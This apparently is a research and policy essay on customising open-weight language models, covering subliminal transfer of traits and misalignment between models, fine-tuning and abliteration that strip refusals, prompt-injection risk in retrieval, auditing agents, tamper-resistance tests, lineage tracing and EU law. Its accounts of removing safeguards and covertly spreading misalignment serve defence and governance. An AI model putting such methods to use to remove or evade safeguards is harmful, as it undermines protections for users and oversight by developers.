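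The design therefore brings the communities' models together without a rule for settling conflicts between them. It also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the large model and chooses the weights. The small models don't receive one another's comments or approve the final answer, so a community can't object if the summary misrepresents it. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, a later paper, reports that Modular Pluralism falls short on health questions and proposes replacing the fixed community models with agents that simulate different perspectives. That may produce better answers, but the communities would no longer supply the models that represent them.

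### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

One community's model can also change another's without either group intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a second copy on the numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the data never mentioned an animal.

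Misalignment passed between models in the same way. The researchers generated numbers with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while comparison models almost never did.

The effect depends on a common base model. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the first model (the teacher) its trait, and let J be a matrix that describes how the base model's outputs on the training prompts respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. A second copy (the student) that takes one small training step towards those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's original change is

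dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

In theory, if a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher and the changes are small, imitating the teacher never moves the student further away and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompts are about. In the experiments, the trait mostly failed to pass between models with different bases.

Many community-tuned models share a base, since most new variants come from the Qwen family. Sharing a brand name isn't enough, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have different weights. But suppose two forums have each tuned Qwen3-8B, and members of one often paste its model's answers into the other's discussions. When the second forum retrains on its archive, its model may pick up the first model's habits, possibly including a weakened tendency to refuse. Moderators who read every post could miss this. Conversation alone shouldn't have the same effect, since putting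 the numbers in a model's prompt, without any training, didn't pass on the preference in the experiments. How strong the effect would be in an archive that is mostly human writing is unknown.

### What would a direct test need?

A direct test would tune several copies of one base model on the writing or judgments of real communities. It would also need a copy tuned on the same amount of neutral text, because fine-tuning on any text can make a model less capable or less likely to refuse requests.

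The experimenters would then have to check that the agents' values differ before the agents meet. Instructing agents to hold different values is often not enough. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated people the values of real respondents to the World Values Survey, and had them discuss subjects such as unemployment benefits and the retirement age. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2% to 7% drifted away from them over repeated conversations. An experimenter who skipped the check could conclude that agents with different values get on well, when the agents' values had never differed.

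Values and labels would have to vary separately, with at least four kinds of pair:

| | Same label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same values | Shows how well the agents work together at all | Adds the effect of labels |
| Different values | Adds the effect of values | Shows what communities would meet in practice |

Some tasks should have nothing to do with values, such as sharing out rooms in a hall. Others should resemble the convention game, and a few should involve a point that one side can't accept. A single agent should also try the same tasks alone, as in the test by Khatua and colleagues, to show how much of the difficulty comes from having a partner. The experimenters should count agreements that both agents still keep several rounds later. They should also ask members of both communities whether they would have accepted the terms, because otherwise an agent could score well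 by giving away everything its community cares about.

The test would also need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 96% to 81%, the experimenters would need about 70 runs of each setup, or about 380 for a fall from 96% to 91%.

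## Can a community customize a model and keep its safeguards?

A careful community can probably keep most of a model's safeguards if it changes the model as little as possible, tests the result and discards versions that fail. No known method reliably stops a group that has downloaded a model's weights from removing its refusals. A group that wants an uncensored model will ignore safety advice and skip the tests, so only protections inside the weights or a company's hosted service can hinder it.

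### Leaving the weights alone

The safest option is to customise the model with written instructions, retrieved documents or both. This leaves the developer's safety training unchanged, and the group can switch to a better model whenever one appears. The Collective Intelligence Project's three groups worked this way. Instructions require no work beyond writing them, and a volunteer with some programming experience can set up retrieval.

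A group that customizes a model with instructions instead of training may get one that reflects its tastes less closely, since Goyal and colleagues found that training on votes taught models a subreddit's tastes better than instructions did. Instructions and documents can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. An instruction to talk frankly about drugs may make a model frank in conversations where it shouldn't be, and documents can supply dangerous knowledge that the model lacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on text without material relevant to biological weapons could still use such material when it appeared in the prompt.

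Retrieval also exposes a model to attack, because anyone who can post on a forum the model reads can post text designed to get round its safeguards. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, in which attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time. A group can reduce this risk by retrieving only documents that its moderators have approved.

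### Screening the training examples

Before training an adapter, a group can remove examples likely to weaken refusals. A filter for abusive language won't find them all, because examples with harmless content can also weaken refusals. Wang and colleagues tracked how Qwen3-8B's weights drifted in a harmful direction during ordinary training and used that drift to give every example a risk score.

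They first make two altered copies of the model, one trained on harmful answers and one with extra safety training. Comparing the copies with the original gives a harmful direction d and a safe direction s for each weight matrix m. They then work out the change u that one training step on an example would make, and add up the differences:

risk = Σₘ [cos(uₘ, dₘ) − cos(uₘ, sₘ)]

The cosine is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If an example's change to one matrix has a cosine of 0.03 with the harmful direction and 0.01 with the safe one, that matrix adds 0.02 to the risk. The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the change. Without this correction, short answers tended to get high scores whether or not they did much damage, which matters for forums because comments there are often short.

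Wang and colleagues tested the scores by training a separate adapter on each of five sets of 1,000 examples, ranging from the riskiest to the safest. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates.

| Model and data | Riskiest set | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
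| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

The researchers chose training settings that would produce clear damage, so the order of the sets matters more than the exact rates. Scores from Qwen3-8B also worked well for Qwen3-32B, which complied with 28.9% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest set and 2.0% after training on the safest. A group could therefore do the scoring on a small, cheap model. The scores transferred less well from Qwen to Llama, which complied with 28.0% of harmful requests even after training on the safest set.

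These results measure safety and don't show how much of a community's character survives the screening. In a group that helps drug users avoid overdoses, the riskiest examples could easily be the most useful ones. The method also requires someone who can write training code and is willing to make a deliberately harmful copy of the model. One skilled volunteer could do this for many groups that share a base model, but publishing the harmful direction would help people who want to remove safeguards.

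### Adding safety examples and limiting the changes

A simpler precaution is to mix harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the community's own data. The loss then has two parts:

loss = L(community examples) + w × L(safety examples)

The number w sets how much the safety examples count. Public collections of them exist, so this costs almost nothing beyond slightly longer training.

The timing of safety examples seems to matter. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training a model on extra refusals before harmless fine-tuning did not reliably protect its safeguards, but training it on a few safety examples afterwards restored them. A group should add safety examples during or after its own training instead of relying on an earlier round. It should also include good answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, or the model may simply learn to refuse more often.

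The group can also restrict how far the weights move, for example by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of the change. Suppose the community's examples alone would move a weight by a distance d, and the loss curves around that point with steepness h. With a penalty of strength β, the weight moves only

d × h / (h + β)

If β equals h, it moves half as far. But a plain penalty limits useful changes along with harmful ones, so the group loses some of the style it wanted. Goel and colleagues used a more selective penalty to keep a new habit from spreading. It applied to changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. A similar penalty on changes in its answers to harmful prompts could in principle protect refusals.

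Training a small adapter at a low learning rate, with few passes through the data, also limits how much the model changes and requires no new mathematics. But the Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained with an adapter on 5,000 harmless examples still stopped refusing many requests, so a group with a large archive shouldn't rely on these precautions alone.

### Patching a model after tuning

A group may already have a tuned model, or want to use one that a stranger made. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a patch for this situation that needs no further training. The researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the original, safety-trained model and compare its average internal state on each kind. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction v that roughly separates requests the model should refuse from requests it should answer. The patch changes selected weight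 matrices in the tuned model:

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

This scales the component of each matrix's output along v by 1 + λ. With λ at 0.2, the main setting for the small models, that component grows by 20%. The patch can therefore strengthen a signal the tuned model still produces but can't restore one that has disappeared.

The researchers tested the patch on public variants of four base models. In the table, a higher safety score means the model complied with fewer harmful requests, and a higher acceptance score means it answered more of the harmless requests it might have refused. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

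| Base model | Safety: original | Variants | Patched variants | Acceptance: original | Variants | Patched variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

The patch worked best on the smallest Llama, where it more than made up for the safety lost in tuning. The small Qwen variants were, on average, as safe as their original but refused far more harmless requests, and the patch slightly increased those refusals. On the largest model, the patched variants gained 5.6 points in safety but lost 7.6 points in acceptance and 2.5 points on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

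Three of the small Llama variants got worse overall, by one to two points on an average of four scores that also covered misuse for hacking and general ability. For one of them, calculating v with a different set of harmless prompts turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. A small group would have trouble knowing in advance which prompts to use. The scores are also rough, since the three AI judges all agreed on only 22% of responses. The tests used fixed prompts instead of attackers who adapt.

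Calculating v for a small model takes only a minute or two on one older data-centre chip. Most of the work is in testing the patched model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the patch as easily as add it, so it only helps people who want their model to be safer.

### Having a company check the job

Using a company's tuning service takes the least technical skill, and the company can filter the finished model's prompts and answers. OpenAI's service is already closed to new groups, according to the schedule in its *Deprecations*. Microsoft's service trains adapters and requires a subscription to Azure, the company's cloud business.

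A company can also inspect each fine-tuning job before it lets anyone use the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an AI agent for this, running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the training data, question the model from before and after tuning, and run a set of harmful requests. It then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10. It audited eight covertly harmful jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the audits of harmless jobs, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful ones.

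That is good for such well-disguised jobs, but a company would still have a lot of checking to do. If 100 of its 10,000 jobs were harmful, at these rates the agent would catch 56 of them, miss 44, and flag 99 harmless jobs. Nearly two thirds of the flagged jobs would be harmless. The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits that covered only five jobs. Having another agent review ten separate audits worked better, though it costs more than a single audit. It caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

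Some of the alarms about seemingly harmless jobs were justified. For example, a model tuned to learn Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Such an alarm would help a well-meaning group if the company explained the problem instead of just rejecting the job. However, Egler and colleagues found that subtle accidental damage was still hard to judge. Auditing does more to stop people from deliberately removing safeguards than anything a group can do for itself, but only on that company's service. A group that fails an audit can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals for a few dollars.

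### Building resistance into the base model

Developers have therefore tried to make safeguards that survive later training. Booster, for example, adds a term to safety training that measures how much the model would learn from one harmful step:

loss = L(safety) + λ × [h(w) − h(w′)]

Here h is the model's loss on harmful answers, w is its current weights, and w′ is its weights after a simulated harmful step. Training favours weights from which such a step lowers h only slightly. Another method, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that refusals become less sensitive to later changes. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a combination of the two. The developer does all the work before release, so communities that use the model need no extra money or skill.

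These defences have performed poorly in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to undo the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and searched for the most effective settings against each. They succeeded with all 21, and each model kept at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. On a scale where 1 is a fully compliant, specific and convincing harmful answer, every model reached at least 0.74. Some defences also damaged the model. A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called TAR scored about 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version.

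The same defences look more useful against accidents. After harmless tuning, Llama 3 8B had an average harm score of 0.35, or 0.26 with a defence called CRL. After deliberate tampering, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. Hossain and colleagues also tried a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful, which is closer to what might happen with a badly moderated archive. A carefully adjusted version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score afterwards from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama 3 8B without instruction training, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

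Removing dangerous material before pretraining keeps the model from ever acquiring the knowledge that refusals are supposed to guard. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology relevant to weapons. Their software checked each document against a list of suspicious terms and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small classifier could then review the rest, although the strictest version discarded them. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost around $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. It used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

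The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. But O'Brien and colleagues were testing their own method, and outside testers have often found earlier defences much weaker than their inventors reported. None of the defences O'Brien's team tried, alone or together, withstood further training combined with retrieved documents.

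Bengio and colleagues note that data filtering seems more effective against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to encourage someone to hurt themselves. Only the developer that pretrains a model can filter its pretraining data, so a community has to choose a base model trained on filtered data, if a suitable one exists.

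Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature". They cited research showing that fewer than 100 training examples could reverse "unlearning", a technique meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. They considered filtering more robust. Hossain and colleagues published tests three months later that support the conclusion that protections are immature, but the tests didn't cover filtering.

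### A choice for a patients' forum

An online forum for people with chronic pain might have 3,000 members, a large archive, two volunteer programmers and $500. Its members might want a chatbot that talks about medicines as plainly as they do and understands what living with pain is like. The chatbot would have to answer some questions about doses to be of any use to them, but answering all of them would be dangerous, because some members take strong painkillers and some will be in despair.

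The forum should start with a good existing model, a page of instructions and a library of leaflets that a pharmacist has approved. It should leave its archive of old posts out of the library at first, because they contain bad advice and private details, and anyone could have written them. The volunteers could then collect 200 typical questions and ask members to compare the customised model's answers with the ordinary model's, without knowing which is which. If members are happy with the customised answers, the forum doesn't need to train a model.

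If the model's facts are right but its manner is wrong, the forum could train a small adapter on about 300 new answers that members write and the pharmacist checks. Retrieval would still supply the facts. The volunteers should mix in safety examples, including frank answers to reasonable questions about medicines, and save copies of the adapter at several points during training. Training Qwen3-8B on the members' answers would cost about 10 cents at Tinker's price, assuming 200 words an answer and three passes through the data. That would leave nearly all of the forum's $500 for the pharmacist's time and testing.

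Before release, it should run the same tests on the original model and on the customised one, with the instructions and library in place:

- Harmful requests, including ones that a pain forum is likely to receive, such as requests for help with self-harm or with obtaining drugs by fraud.
- Harmless questions that sound alarming, such as whether two strong medicines are safe together or what to do after a missed dose.
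- Ordinary medical questions, with the pharmacist checking the answers for mistakes and omissions.
- Long conversations in which a user gradually becomes more distressed or more insistent.

People should read a good sample of the answers themselves, because scoring software can mistake a refusal for compliance or the reverse. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 tests, that chance is still 5% when p is 1%, so a failure rate of up to about 1% remains plausible. At that rate, if members sent 500 such requests a year, they would get about five bad answers. The forum would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower the plausible maximum to 0.1%.

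If the adapter fails the tests, the forum can go back to instructions and retrieval. If it passes, the volunteers should run the model on a service they control, because anyone could alter the weights if they were published. They should also repeat the tests whenever they change the base model, the adapter or the library.

Some of the risk would remain hard to estimate. The volunteers can't think of everything that 3,000 people will ask, and the experiments on harmless tuning relied more on general instructions and exam questions than on the way patients talk to one another. A model that passes every single-question test may still respond badly to someone who has confided in it for weeks. Members may also put too much trust in a chatbot that sounds like a fellow patient, and the forum could learn this only after release, from members' complaints and any conversations they agreed to share.

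## Who can enforce common limits across thousands of variants?

No single organisation can enforce common limits on every variant. Developers can set conditions on their models and hosting sites can delete files, but both have almost no power over a copy on a private computer. Governments can punish makers and users. Enforcement works best on groups that can be identified and located. Someone hurt by the pain forum's chatbot could sue the forum, but most makers of uncensored models are known only by an account name.

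### Developers and their licences

A developer that lets people download a model has little control left besides the licence, which sets the terms on which others may use and alter it. Meta's Llama licence includes a policy that forbids using the model for weapons work or many kinds of crime, and Meta can withdraw permission from anyone who breaks the policy. But Meta first has to find out who broke it, and someone who loses permission still has a copy of the model.

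Many base models come with no acceptable-use policy. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that puts no limits on harmful use. Most new variants start from Qwen models, so their makers are often not bound by any such limits.

Developers probably rarely enforce their licences against makers of variants, though nobody seems to have counted how often they do. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's descendants tend to carry more permissive licences than the model itself, often in breach of the original terms. Hugging Face has occasionally cited someone else's terms when removing a model. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder of the site took down one such model partly because the terms of the underlying software ruled out political uses, though similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

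EU law gives developers a small reason to avoid restrictive licences. The AI Act excuses many open-source developers from some paperwork. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude licences from this exemption if they allow only research or require extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. Llama's licence has a user threshold of this kind.

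### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face can delete a file without going to court. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer. (Abliteration removes refusals by editing the part of a model that produces them.) The policy doesn't clearly cover these models, since a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for hacking.

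In early October, Hugging Face removed a variant of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model, that had "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same maker, though users must accept conditions before downloading it. The maker claims this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face also left up a third variant, from a different account, whose makers say they built it for offensive cybersecurity and tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one. If it removes models because of their names, makers can avoid removal by choosing blander ones.

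Enforcement is also patchy where the policy is clear. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. It removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities after press investigations in 2025, but in June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others remained. In July, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026), the watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine top image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. It also found that only 3% of tools had any moderation.

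### Why deleting a model rarely gets rid of it

Anyone who has downloaded a model can upload it again. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people because of pressure from payment processors. It gave the original uploaders a short time before removal. Users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they reappeared on Hugging Face. The payment companies got Civitai to change its rules, but the models moved to another site.

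If a model has ten copies, and hosts have a 90% chance of finding and removing each one independently of the others, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At least one copy therefore survives about 65% of the time. Ten copies is realistic for a model from a popular maker, since 10a Labs found one maker whose models averaged more than nine compressed copies each.

A site can automatically block exact copies of a model by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But compressing the model or training it slightly further changes the hash, so this method misses altered copies.

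Removing uncensored models can still make them harder for casual users to find. Ten models accounted for nearly half of the downloads in the study by Lin and colleagues, so a host could make a difference without finding every variant. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering finished models to everyone.

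### Tracing a variant back to its parent

Makers can name a variant's base model on Hugging Face, but they don't have to, and nobody checks what they write. Lineage tracing means trying to identify a model's parent from its weights or behaviour. A developer could use it to find models its licence covers, and a host could use it to find altered copies of a model it had removed.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared the behaviour of 305 models from 153 organisations. They gave each model the same 600 prompts, converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, and compressed these into one short list per model. Models with similar lists are likely to be related, and the comparison revealed undocumented relationships. But the distance between two lists is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first.

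Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, get the direction from a side effect of training. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and any model later tuned from it inherits the increase. For a set of examples from one task, they calculate

δ(f → m) = average of (Sₘ − S_f)

Here S is the average log probability per token that a model gives to an example's answer, f is a possible parent and m is the model whose parent they want to find. In this invented case, a higher (less negative) number means a better fit:

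| Model | S on legal answers | S on recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Model A | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| Model B | −1.4 | −1.8 |

Model A improves on the base model only for legal answers, and Model B improves on Model A only for recipes. The likely order is therefore base model, then A, then B. If B were A's parent, training A would have had to undo B's progress on recipes. The full method scores every possible parent-child pair, then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

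Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small family trees they built from three base models and seven tasks. With the actual training examples, it identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models.

The test was much easier than tracing models on Hugging Face would be. The method needs a list of every task the models were trained on and assumes that no model in the tree is missing. It can't handle merged models, which have more than one parent. Getting one parent in four wrong is acceptable when deciding which models to investigate, but not when accusing someone of breaking a licence. A host could also directly compare the weights of the models it stores, as some earlier methods do. Even a perfect family tree wouldn't show which variants no longer refuse harmful requests, so the host would still have to test them.

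### How EU law treats people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly one that can do many different tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even from abroad or for free. If a developer uploads a model to a public site, the provider is the developer, not the site.

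Under the Commission's guidelines, a group that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose). The guidelines' rough test is whether the group used more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. A common estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

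C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Qwen3-8B has about eight billion weights and trained on about 36 trillion tokens. A club might train it on a million words of discussion, or 1.3 million tokens, three times over.

| Training | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's original training | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The Commission's threshold for modifying it | 5.8 × 10²³ |
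| The club's three passes | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |

The threshold is about three million times the computing the club used. Training an adapter would take somewhat less computing, because the original weights stay fixed. To reach the threshold, the club would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens, which would cost around $5 million at Tinker's price instead of less than $2. If a group can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model's training used, a fixed threshold applies instead, about 3.3 × 10²² operations for most models. That is still more than 170,000 times what the club used.

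Removing a model's refusals also takes very little computing. Volkov did it to Llama 3 8B in five minutes on one chip. Even an H100 at full speed would perform only about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time. The compute test therefore can't distinguish a harmless hobby model from an uncensored one.

In principle, the European Commission could treat more modifiers as providers. The one-third test is only indicative, the guidelines aren't binding, and removing the safeguards from a very capable model might change its systemic risk with hardly any training. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents this as support for innovation.

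Even a group that crossed the threshold for an ordinary model would mainly have to document its changes, respect copyright law and summarise its training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, about six times the compute used for Qwen3-8B, although the Commission can also designate smaller models. So for a typical community-tuned model, these rules don't require anyone to keep the refusals working. The rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants, will not apply until December 2027.

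Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far it seems to be focusing on large companies. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, including Qwen3-8B, have until August 2027 to comply.

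### A new ban that applies to small variants

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the duties of general-purpose model providers unchanged, so the Commission's test for modifiers still stands. But it added bans that don't depend on compute, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

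Nobody may put a system on the market if its purpose is to produce such material. A general image generator is also illegal if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it "without requiring significant technical modification". A system built on an adapter that undresses people in images is therefore illegal, however little training the adapter took.

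The bans cover AI systems, and an adapter file on a hosting site may not count as an AI system. It is also unclear whether removing safeguards in five minutes is a "significant" modification. If it isn't, developers of open-weight image models may have to prevent users from removing safeguards, and no known method does that reliably. The amendment's preamble softens this by stating that a reasonable response to misuse depends partly on how the developer released the system, including as open source.

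Britain and the United States have so far concentrated on the images. Transformer reported in June that sharing such images without consent was illegal in both countries, and that creating them was illegal in Britain and some American states. Neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools, though Britain had passed a ban that wasn't yet in effect.

California nearly made developers responsible for other people's variants. SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that cheaply modified copies didn't enable catastrophes. The duty would have fallen on companies that could afford it, but they would have struggled to meet it without keeping their weights private.

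### Should sharing weights carry stricter duties?

The case for stricter duties rests mainly on what open-weight models can now do. Stokel-Walker cites a September test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests with its restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, argues that near-frontier capability is now available to anyone, whatever their intentions. Developers also can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

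Not everyone who makes or studies uncensored models accepts this. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, software that removes refusals, calls safety training censorship and says removing it just turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, says he feels torn.

The stronger objection is that restrictions would also hurt people who have no interest in uncensored models. AI Singapore could build SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages, and EPFL could build Meditron for medicine, because other organisations had published weights. A global company has little reason to adapt a model for a language with few paying customers. Researchers would lose a lot too, since most of the experiments on how fine-tuning damages safeguards required access to weights. Compliance costs are also harder for small groups to bear. A $20,000 safety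 audit would be trivial for Alibaba, but it is 40 times the pain forum's entire budget.

These costs are a good reason not to put heavy duties on everyone who shares an adapter. They are a weaker argument against duties on the few companies that release the most capable models, because most community projects can use smaller ones. Those duties could include testing how dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its refusals. Identity checks for downloads are another possibility, and the Commission's guidelines allow them for open-source models if they don't unfairly exclude people, for example by country.

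This compromise may not last, because small models keep improving and may eventually gain the abilities that make today's largest ones dangerous. It also depends on cooperation between countries. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced open-weight models. If only American companies had stricter duties, communities would still use Qwen and criminals would still use GLM.

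### Limits on use and limits in the weights

The law can enforce many common limits even when they aren't built into a model's weights. Fraud, blackmail and harassment have victims who can complain, and police can investigate the person responsible without knowing which model they used. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* explains that an EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce and then publish fake sexually explicit material of people. The new EU ban also treats users separately from providers. A user breaks the law by using an image generator to undress a colleague, however well protected the generator is, but not by drawing landscapes with a poorly protected one.

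Holding the organisation that runs a model responsible suits most community-tuned models, because that organisation is usually known. A hospital is responsible for the advice its chatbot gives, whether the hospital changed the model's weights or only wrote instructions for it. Regulators can inspect the service, and the hospital can filter the chatbot's answers and keep records. Hosting sites don't need to judge what a variant's values should be.

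Punishment is not enough if one successful attack could kill thousands of people. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can ask it for help with nerve gas without leaving a record anywhere else, so the first sign of the crime may be the attack. Police can still watch for purchases of the ingredients, but limits on what the model can do have to be in place before its developer releases it. The developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, or keep the weights private if tests show that the model would be too dangerous with its refusals removed. Punishment is of some use against hacking, which is illegal in most countries, but the attackers are often anonymous and abroad.

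Hate speech and false claims about elections are easier to deal with at the point of use, because people can see the harm and each country's courts can apply their own rules to the speaker.
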